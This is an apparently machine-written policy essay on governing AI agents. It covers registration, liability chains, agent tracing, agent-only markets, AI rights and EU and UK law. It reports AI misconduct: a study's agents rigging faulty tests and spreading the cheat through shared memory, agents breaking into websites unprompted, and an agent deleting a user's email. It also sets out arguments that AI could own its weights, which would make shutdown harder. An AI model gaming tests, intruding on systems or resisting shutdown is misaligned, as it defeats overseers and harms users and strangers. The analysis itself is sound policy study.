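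The system is a poor fit for people who run their own agents. The draft counts someone who operates an agent only for themselves as a provider, so a person who runs OpenClaw at home would have to register with the FTC as a company does, and a platform could refuse them access if they didn't. Most of the duties also make little sense for these people. The rule against steering a user's purchases for a commission, for example, protects users from providers, and in this case they are the same person.

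A full exemption for hobbyists would be easy to abuse, because a company or a criminal could present 10,000 agents as the projects of 10,000 hobbyists. It would be better to exempt hobbyists from registration but limit each of their agents to one user's account and roughly as many requests as a person could make by hand. The platform could issue each agent's credential itself after the user signed in. This limited exemption would also protect people who do not trust any provider with their email and would otherwise have to choose between a registered company's assistant and none.

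### Whether the technology is ready

Goodman objects in Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that prerequisites for the scheme, such as reliable protection of privacy and security, are "not yet in place". The draft partly accounts for this by directing NIST to find or develop standards for delegation, agent identity, revocation and auditable records. But NIST's demonstration project on agent identity was still in the planning stage in November.

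The draft's timetable makes the problem worse because platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, while NIST's standards and the FTC's authentication rules would not be due until day 180. The whole act would take effect within a year, whether or not the standards worked. Platforms would have to build their interfaces before the standards were due and might then have to rebuild them. A badly designed interface could expose millions of accounts.

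If Congress waits until every standard is finished, platforms will decide for themselves which assistants to admit, as Amazon has already started to do. Congress could instead tie each kind of access to the safeguards it needs. Platforms could let assistants search public prices almost immediately, because that requires little more than a limit on traffic. They could allow refundable bookings once they can verify a spending limit and cancel a delegation within minutes. Access to bank transfers and account settings should wait until the standards have worked for smaller purchases.

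## Keeping groups of agents answerable to people

Registration and certification cover one assistant and one provider at a time. But to book a hotel room, a user's assistant may deal with a travel company's agent, a hotel group's agent and a program that sets room prices, without anyone reviewing the transaction. If the room is in the wrong city, each company can blame another. Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another, and a market where agents trade mostly among themselves can produce prices that nobody intended.

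### How cheating spreads among agents

The most detailed evidence on bad habits comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School study of 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it. The agents ran on five OpenAI models and one Anthropic model, but about 80% used gpt-5.6-luna.

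Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The agent was instructed not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

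When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of each member's earlier code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Even in the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
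|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on catching violations. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. The rejected code showed them a way to pass a test that honest code failed. Removing the rejected code from the file might help, but Vaid did not test this.

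Warnings worked if they came before the file had labels marking the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent posted a message about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the file had no labels, and 82% cheated if it already had them. In another experiment without labels, two warnings cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 2.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

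The habit of cheating seems to depend on what is in an agent's memory, because the models did not change. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Clearing agents' memory between tasks may therefore limit the spread of cheating.

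These rates don't show how often deployed agents cheat, because every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a buyer shouldn't assume that all of one company's models are immune.

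### Why approving agents one at a time is not enough

A certifier who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have recorded a cheating rate of 7%. The same model, under the same rule, cheated 94% of the time after it saw a teammate succeed. Even a low individual rate makes a first cheat likely in a large team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is

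1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%

Suppose a company's booking agents have a $600 limit for lodging and a separate budget for conference fees. They share a memory of expense claims that the finance software accepted. One agent gets a $900 room approved by recording $300 of it as a conference fee. Every other agent can now find that claim in the shared memory.

Certifiers should therefore also test agents in a group, with an accepted violation planted in the shared record. They should publish both rates. They can't test every combination, since even 30 agents form 435 pairs, but a standard test group would show which agents easily copy violations. Deployers can follow Vaid's advice to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and to let honest agents raise an alarm before then. In the expenses example, the company would compare each claim with the hotel's invoice before adding it to the shared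 memory.

### Responsibility along a chain

When agents pass work to one another, somebody has to remain responsible for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for this in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). It starts with "contract-first decomposition", which allows an agent to hand over a task only if the result can be verified. Otherwise, the agent must divide the task into smaller ones until their results can be verified. For example, nobody can verify "find a good hotel", but a program can check that every room on a list is refundable, costs under $600 and is within a mile of the meeting. The user can then choose from the list.

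The two sides then agree on the price, the limits of the delegated authority, the reports the receiving agent must send, and the penalties for failure.

When the assistant books through a travel company's agent, it has no contract with the hotel group and may be unable to inspect the work of the hotel group's agent. The travel company's agent therefore checks that work and sends the assistant a signed report. The assistant checks the work of the travel company's agent, and then the signed report.

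Liability follows the same contracts. If the hotel group's agent books the wrong date, the assistant's provider claims against the travel company, which is liable even though its subcontractor made the mistake. The travel company then claims against the hotel group. For very long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose adding "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and get new authority from the user. Since software cannot pay damages under current law, a company would have to accept the liability on the agent's behalf.

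A company could also post a bond before its agent starts work, and lose it if the work proves bad. For the bond to deter cheating, it has to satisfy

chance of being caught × bond > gain from cheating

If a hotel gains $50 by supplying a worse room and the assistant detects this one time in four, the bond must exceed $200 to deter it. That is affordable for one booking, but a small hotel with 1,000 open bookings would have $200,000 tied up. Insurance would be cheaper for honest firms.

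A signed report proves that the travel company's agent approved the booking, but the booking could still be wrong if the agent checked it poorly. If both agents run on the same model, they may miss the same errors, and Vaid's results suggest that they could also learn the same shortcuts. Someone outside the chain should check a sample of the expensive or irreversible tasks.

Small misunderstandings can also accumulate as a request passes from agent to agent. If each of four agents preserves the user's meaning 95% of the time, all four preserve it only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). An agent will carry out a range of instructions without questioning them. Tomašev and colleagues call this range its "zone of indifference", a term from research on human organisations, and want agents to stop and ask when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context.

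Adding a person to the chain does not solve this if the person has no real control. An employee who must approve 3,000 agent bookings in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues warn against such a "moral crumple zone", where a person serves mainly to take the blame. A rule that holds a human reviewer responsible should also guarantee the reviewer enough time, information and power to stop the agent.

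### Tracing agents to someone responsible

These contracts only help if the parties can find one another, and strangers have no contract. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents. They compare training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and point out that safe roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras.

One such system would link an agent's actions to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the person's or company's name private. Each running copy of an agent would also have an identifier that links it to any subagents it creates, so a hotel that received 100 reservations from 20 subagents could see that the reservations had a common source.

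Chan and colleagues also propose a separate interface for agents, like the one in the AI AGENT Act. If malicious instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a booking site could shut off that interface while people continued to book. Another proposed system would reverse harmful actions, for example by cancelling every reservation an agent made after a certain time.

Some of these tools are useful even if only one company adopts them. A deployer can already build a way to undo its own agents' mistakes, but an identifier has little use until other companies recognise it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm is still less mature. Legislators who mandate identifiers should therefore also fund work on remedies, because finding the responsible company does not restore the hotel's lost bookings.

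Certificates can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that websites certified by TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices, were significantly less trustworthy than other sites. The certificate was easy to get, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from it.

Tracing an agent to an account may be possible without registering every agent in advance. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method that places "canaries", which are distinctive words or ideas, in content the agent processes. The company that supplies the agent can then search its records for the canaries and identify the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and canaries based on meaning held up against attempts to remove them. The method needs a supplier that keeps records and cooperates, so it would probably fail if someone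 ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

### Separate markets for agents

Tracing a transaction to the agent's owner helps less when thousands of properly identified agents cause a problem together. Researchers think automated trading programs reacting to one another caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) fear that something similar could happen in markets where AI agents trade, and that the losses could spread to everyone else.

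*Virtual Agent Economies* describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another. People could design it deliberately, or it could emerge by accident as they adopt agents. Its permeability, the extent to which events inside it affect the ordinary economy, could also vary. According to the paper, an accidental and highly permeable agent economy is likely unless people change course.

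One way to limit how much trading between agents affects the human economy is to give agents their own currency and have people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. Suppose two assistants want the last room near a conference. One gives up the room in return for agent currency from the other, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. If the exchange let each user's assistant buy at most $600 of agent currency a day, a bidding war that pushed the room's price to the equivalent of $5,000 could take no more than $600 from a user's bank account that day.

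Such a currency could also make bargaining fairer if every user received the same amount. Tomašev and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and remaining money to their own. But they concede that a more capable agent may still bid more effectively. Equal budgets would also do little to make bargaining fairer if rich users could buy more.

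The separation can never be complete. A hotel has to pay its staff in ordinary money, so it will accept the agents' currency only if it can exchange it. The limit that protects users from a bidding war would also make the hotel wait for its money. No single company or government can set the permeability of the whole market, because agents would move to wherever the rules were looser. For ordinary purchases, regulators could get much of the benefit by limiting the speed and size of payments and by halting trading after sudden price changes, as stock exchanges do.

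### Agents that nobody owns or directs

All these designs assume that someone is responsible for each agent, but that may not remain true. A subagent may outlast its user's account, like the one that kept making and cancelling hotel reservations. A founder could set up a company whose rules require it to follow an agent's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Or an agent could sell a service, such as finding cheap hotel rooms, and use the income to rent its own computing power.

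| Approach | How it would work | Who would pay a hotel for 100 false reservations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Services refuse any agent without an identified owner | Whoever launched the agent, if anyone can find them | The agent can use services that do not check |
| Human guarantor | A person or company vouches for the agent and can stop it | The guarantor | Someone with no money or control may sign for a fee |
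| Legal standing | A court can hold the agent liable and seize its assets | The agent, if it has assets | Its creators may use it to avoid their own liability |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) supports a form of ban in which an agent with no clear owner could not register, and one that lost contact with its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired. Every service in the system would then refuse it. Enforcing the ban wouldn't require finding the computer the agent runs on, but the agent could still operate outside the system.

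A guarantor gives victims someone to claim from. Ferreira's requirement that every agent have an owner who can stop it would prevent the worst arrangements, in which a stranger signs for 1,000 agents without being able to control any. The law should also require insurance or a deposit that grows with the number of agents.

Giving AI agents legal standing need not be radical. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that the law can separate and recombine for different purposes. It compares ownerless agents to ships. A court can seize a ship to pay a debt even when its owner is out of reach, and it could likewise seize an agent's funds and rented computers without anyone having to decide whether the agent is conscious.

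A developer could give an agent $1,000, release it, and argue that the agent alone is liable for a $20,000 break-in. It would be sensible to first require a guarantor for any agent that makes purchases or contracts, then have services refuse agents without one, and finally let courts seize the assets of any that still manage to transact. Whoever created or released the agent should also remain liable.

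### Whether rights for AI would make people safer

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AI systems certain rights, as well as obligations, would protect people from them. Their argument concerns future systems that have their own goals and could seriously harm humanity, not today's hotel assistants.

Salib and Goldstein's argument uses the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sides each get 2 points if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), so both attack and each ends up with 1. They think present law puts people and advanced AI in this position, because people can switch off or retrain an AI at will and the AI has no lawful way to protect its interests.

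"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A right not to suffer needless harm, like those that protect some animals, would have little effect because it would not give both sides something to lose. Contracts and property would let people and AI systems make many small trades, and either side would lose future trades if it attacked the other.

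In a simple model, if trade is worth v a year and has a chance c of continuing each year, its total expected value is

v ÷ (1 − c)

If trade is worth 1 point a year and an attack brings a single gain of 10, a 95% chance each year that trade continues makes peace worth 20 points, so peace is better. At 80%, peace is worth only 5, and attacking is better. The model also shows a weakness in the proposal. If AI systems became able to produce everything they needed, trade with people would be worth little to them, and the threat of losing it would no longer keep the peace.

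Another objection is that rights could make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights law already balances one person's rights against the safety of others, and requires fair procedures when they conflict. It argues that a shutdown protocol would be at least as safe and practical with such rights as without them. That is plausible only if an operator can suspend an AI immediately and hold the hearing later, because a month of legal argument would not stop agents like those that broke into Hugging Face.

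The scope of the rights matters too. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computers it needs to exist. An operator would find it much harder to justify switching off a machine that legally belonged to the AI than freezing the AI's bank account.

There is little reason to grant current agents any of these rights, because the case for the rights depends on systems that value their future and can judge whether people will keep a bargain. The case also applies only to violent conflict, and AI systems that owned property and traded peacefully might still acquire most of the economy.

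### When every agent obeys and people still lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI rebels and every agent does what its principal asks.

Suppose a hotel's owner tells an agent to get the best return on the building. The site has a good electricity connection, so a data centre company's agent offers more than guests would pay, and the hotel closes. Both agents followed their instructions, and one closure does little harm. But if machines can outbid people for land and energy in every town, an economy could grow quickly while getting worse at providing what people need.

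Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People also steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. The researchers think this dependence on people may matter more than those deliberate choices, but is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

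AI would weaken both kinds of influence by replacing people's work and judgement. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI would also help them do so more efficiently. These problems would reinforce one another, because companies can use money to change laws and governments can use laws to shape culture. Eventually, people would no longer control enough resources to influence what happens, or perhaps even to survive.

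They compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. If AI companies paid most taxes, any government might be in the same position. Distributing that tax revenue to citizens would help them buy things but also make them dependent on the government for their income.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders. The account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike or vote for restrictions long before the process is complete, which could cause serious conflict instead of a smooth decline.

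The objection is strong against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene. They argue that resisting brings a competitive disadvantage. A company that keeps people in charge may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. Resistance would have to work in several countries at once, which is possible but hard.

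The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. Retired people do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians court their votes. Established institutions can evidently protect people who are not economically necessary. But neither example shows that institutions would protect people if almost no one were economically necessary and machines had replaced the officials and police who might refuse an unjust order.

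Kulveit and colleagues accept that living standards could rise while people's share of economic power shrank. They would still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose what to do with its resources. Someone who cares mainly about comfort and security might not mind, but would still have to explain what would protect that comfort once people had no influence.

### What could be measured

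Growth and living standards could look healthy throughout this process, so governments would need other measures to detect it. Most of the measures in the table come from Kulveit and colleagues, who do not say what level of each would be dangerous.

| Measure | What a change could indicate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital | Production depends less on workers | The output may still serve people well |
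| Money that agents spend without supervision | Fewer people consider what the economy buys | Someone may approve purchases without reading them |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Managers direct less investment | Managers may sign decisions that they did not make |
| Share of popular books, videos and news that people created | People have less influence on culture | People may direct what the AI produces |
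| Complexity of new laws | Citizens can no longer follow what governments do | Laws were complicated before AI |

Unsupervised spending is a good first thing to measure because payment providers could report it if agents used their own credentials. But the definition shouldn't count spending as supervised just because someone approved it. Suppose a company's agents spend $10 million a year and employees approve $8 million of it. If approval counted as supervision, official figures would list 80% of the spending as supervised. But if the company inserted fake requests as a test and employees caught only 5% of them, almost none of the spending would have received a real review. Statistics agencies should ask companies for this catch rate as well as the approval rate.

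These figures measure how much AI does, but not whether people could still change course. To test that, a company or government department could order its agents to stop using a major supplier, then time the change and count how many agents kept using that supplier. It could also run an essential service without agents for a day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, so that they keep the skills to judge its work. If a travel department could no longer book a room without agents, it would find it hard to notice when they choose badly, or to replace them.

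## Choosing between guidance, existing law and new law

Once designers know what the rules for agents should require, they have to decide how much legal force to give them. For example, one rule might be that a payment system should enforce the user's $600 limit, so that the assistant's instructions are not the only safeguard. A government could publish this rule as advice, treat a deployer that ignores it as breaking existing consumer law, or pass a statute that makes the check compulsory.

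| | Voluntary guidance | Existing law applied to agents | New law for agents or advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Singapore's framework | British consumer law | The EU AI Act, or the proposed AI AGENT Act |
| Who must comply | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Every business that the law already covers | The companies and uses that the legislature defines |
| Who enforces it | Customers and insurers, if anyone | Existing regulators and courts | A regulator with new powers |
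| How fast it can change | Months | Months for a regulator's advice, years for court rulings | Usually years |
| Cost to a small firm | Staff time | Legal advice on how old rules apply to a new product | Testing and paperwork, sometimes tens of thousands of euros per system |

### Where advice is enough

Guidance is the easiest form to correct. Singapore revised its framework four months after publishing it. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on, so Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations.

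Advice works best when following it also benefits the company. A deployer has good reason to check totals against the user's limit, because the check is cheap and prevents complaints. But following advice against steering would cost it $56 each time the assistant books the $480 hotel instead of the $560 one.

Voluntary promises by large developers have the same weakness, because even a well-written promise binds only the companies that sign it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses a document that the White House and leading AI companies released as a step toward self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the document a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered.

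### Britain's reliance on existing law

On 30 October 2026 the four British regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes each regulator's work and their plans to cooperate as more people use agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) sums up the message as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, especially to the companies that offer them to consumers.

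The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, had already given businesses more detailed advice in March. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A deployer therefore cannot escape responsibility by blaming the agent's autonomy or the developer. The CMA expects businesses to test agents before use, have people regularly check the agents' decisions, and fix problems quickly.

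The comparison with employees avoids a difficulty in the law of vicarious liability, where a court must find a wrongdoer and software cannot legally be one. Liability under consumer law depends on how the business treated its customer, so nobody has to show that the agent itself did wrong. However, this does not help people who are not customers, such as a stranger whose website the agent damages.

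The CMA's advice is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the statutes behind it are. The CMA can fine a company that breaks them up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may make it compensate consumers. A court could disagree with the CMA about how those statutes apply to agents.

Meta's assistant Muse was an early test of this approach. Meta told the CMA several weeks in advance that it planned to launch Muse in Britain. After discussions with the regulator, Meta changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, and Muse launched on 24 November. The CMA (2026) did not specify the changes, so it is hard to know how much users gained. But the regulator obtained them before most British users had seen the product, without a new statute or a lawsuit.

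The result depended partly on Meta's willingness to talk. In a letter to ministers that Loosemore quotes, the DRCF's members complained that companies' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Consumer law does not require companies to get approval before launching an assistant, so a regulator may first hear of one from the news.

Regulators also have limited time. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations in the 18 months since it gained the power to enforce consumer law directly. It opened six of them in April 2026 or later, into companies such as Ryanair and Trainline. Since April it has also settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. This is a respectable record for a new system, but the CMA will have to divide its time between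 AI assistants and other concerns such as airlines, train tickets and car parks.

An agent can also bring its provider under rules the provider didn't expect. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under British financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, make payments or take investment decisions for consumers. If the hotel assistant offered to spread the $560 over six months, its provider might need to comply with rules written for lenders and brokers. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

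Small companies may find it hard to work out which of these laws apply. The DRCF opened an innovation hub in October 2025, with agents as its first subject, so that developers could discuss new products informally with several regulators (DRCF, 2026). Such help eases the burden of uncertainty without reducing anyone's legal protection.

Consumer law also leaves out dealings with the state. Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service, noted that no senior figure in government had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. If an assistant enters the wrong income on a benefits claim, its user could lose money needed for rent or face an accusation of fraud. Consumer law does not settle who must correct the claim or whether the user gets paid in the meantime.

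### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its strictest duties, short of outright bans, depend on a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. The act classes certain uses as high-risk in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but one that books hotels is not, even if it does so without human approval.

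Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The systems must also log events automatically, and deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties match much of what a designer would want for any agent, but a company could formally meet the oversight duty with a reviewer who approves everything. The act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may not help much, since many testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

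Some duties apply outside the high-risk areas. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. If the hotel assistant calls the reception desk to ask about late check-in, it must make clear that it is not a person.

The act also regulates general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must document their models and give companies that build on those models the information they need. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

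The EU amended the AI Act's timetable in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems without changing the duties themselves.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including some kinds of manipulation |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
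| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses on the act's list, such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys |

### Whether a general agent escapes the act

Critics argue that risk classes based on intended use do not suit an agent that can do almost anything. Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks a general assistant to "sort out reception for the summer". The assistant finds 80 old job applications in the owner's email, ranks them and invites five people to interviews. These are the tasks that make a hiring system high-risk. But the assistant's provider sold it for everyday office work and excluded hiring in its instructions, and the owner never asked for a ranking.

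The act partly closes this gap. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use. This rule works when a company knowingly turns a general assistant into a hiring tool, but it works badly for the hotel's owner, who may not know what the assistant did and cannot examine the model.

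The cost would also be out of proportion. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses. A recruitment company can spread that over thousands of vacancies, but the hotel has only one. The owner would probably stop using the assistant for hiring or use it without telling anyone.

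The rules on general-purpose models do not fill the gap, because the strictest of them concern risks to society as a whole. An unfair ranking of 80 applicants matters to those applicants but is too small a problem for those rules to cover.

One solution would be to judge a general agent by what its tools allow it to do. A provider that excludes hiring from the permitted uses would have to make the agent refuse to rank applicants, or at least stop and warn the user, instead of relying on a sentence in the instructions. This would put the duty on the company that can change the product. But no provider can block every high-risk use, because an agent that can read documents and write email can do some version of most office jobs. The law could therefore require reasonable precautions and excuse a provider whose customer deliberately got around them.

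### Laws that change before they apply

Colorado's experience suggests that a statute is not necessarily more dependable than advice, even though it is harder to withdraw. In May 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. According to Forkast's *What is agent compliance*, the replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027. Companies that waited saved money that others may have spent on unnecessary preparation. If legislators do this often, companies will learn to ignore deadlines.

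The EU nearly had the same problem. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, gave final approval to the AI Act amendments on 29 June 2026. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start less than five weeks later, on 2 August. The delay had a practical justification, because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late.

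Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the amendments also simplify some duties for smaller organisations. This helps them, but a small firm that builds a hiring agent will still have to meet the main requirements in December 2027.

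China acted more narrowly on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. It limited the agent's use in banks and state bodies, where a mistake could expose financial records or government secrets. A government can impose and lift such limits quickly because it already supervises banks and runs its own offices. The limits don't protect people who run the agent at home. A limit on one named product can also easily become outdated, since OpenClaw has already had two other names. A better rule would restrict any agent that can run commands with its user's full permissions.

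Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead of a separate AI act. But by November 2026, ministers were planning tougher rules after an OpenAI agent's breach of Medicare had gone unreported for months, as Information Age reported. The breach is a strong argument for a short law requiring that victims be notified promptly, but a weaker one for a broad AI act, which could take years and might still omit that requirement.

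### Testing existing law on three cases

People who think existing law is enough argue, with good reason, that it already applies, that it covers every technology, and that a company cannot escape it by claiming that its product is not an "agent". Supporters of new law reply that existing law is usually enforced after the harm, and only if somebody notices it and can identify a person or company to blame. The strength of each argument depends on the case.

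| Case | British law today | EU AI Act | What a new law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays $900 against a $600 limit | The user probably has a claim if the assistant is a paid service | Hotel booking is not high-risk | An automatic refund |
| It books the $560 hotel for a commission | The provider must be open about the commission | The ban on manipulation probably does not apply | A duty of loyalty, with audits |
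| It breaks into a small hotel's website unprompted | The hotel would have to prove negligence | The developer must reduce such risks, but the hotel gets no compensation | Liability to strangers and a duty to notify them |

**The $900 booking** is the best case for relying on existing law. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that sells a service to a consumer must perform it with reasonable care and skill. The business cannot exclude this duty in its terms, and a court can disregard an unfair limit on compensation. A user who pays for the assistant therefore has a reasonable claim to the extra $300. A user of a free assistant has a weaker claim, because these rights depend on a contract. The remaining problem is that small sums are troublesome to recover, which a rule requiring automatic refunds would solve without a general law on AI.

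**The steered booking.** The CMA's March guidance gives the example of a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. Under the guidance, the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. By that standard, an assistant that hides a 10% commission probably breaks existing law. The CMA also says an assistant should work as its provider presents it, so a company that advertises its assistant as "on your side" could be in trouble for steering users.

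A provider that promises less and discloses its commission could probably still recommend the $560 hotel. Disclosure is a weak protection, since "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect of a persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Courts may not protect users either. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who took commissions for arranging customers' loans did not owe those customers a duty of loyalty, because the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. The court allowed one customer's claim under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large.

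A court might treat a personal assistant differently, because its whole purpose is to act for the user. But somebody would first have to discover the steering and bring a case. The British regulators have set up an online form where people can describe their experiences with agents, but a user who never saw the $480 hotel would have nothing to report. Supporters of a new law therefore have the better argument here, as long as the law includes audits as well as a duty of loyalty.

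The AI Act bans companies from using manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An $80 loss on a decent room is unlikely to count as significant harm to the user, though a regulator might argue that the total loss across 10,000 users does.

Existing law is weakest when an agent harms a stranger, for example by breaking into a small hotel's computer system without being told to. The hotel is not the provider's customer, so consumer law does not help it. Britain's Computer Misuse Act and the American hacking statute cover people who knew they had no right to enter a system, but in this case nobody may have known about the intrusion. That leaves the hotel with a negligence claim, which is costly and difficult.

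The British government seems to accept that there is a gap. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government plans to examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near-misses. It is also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight.

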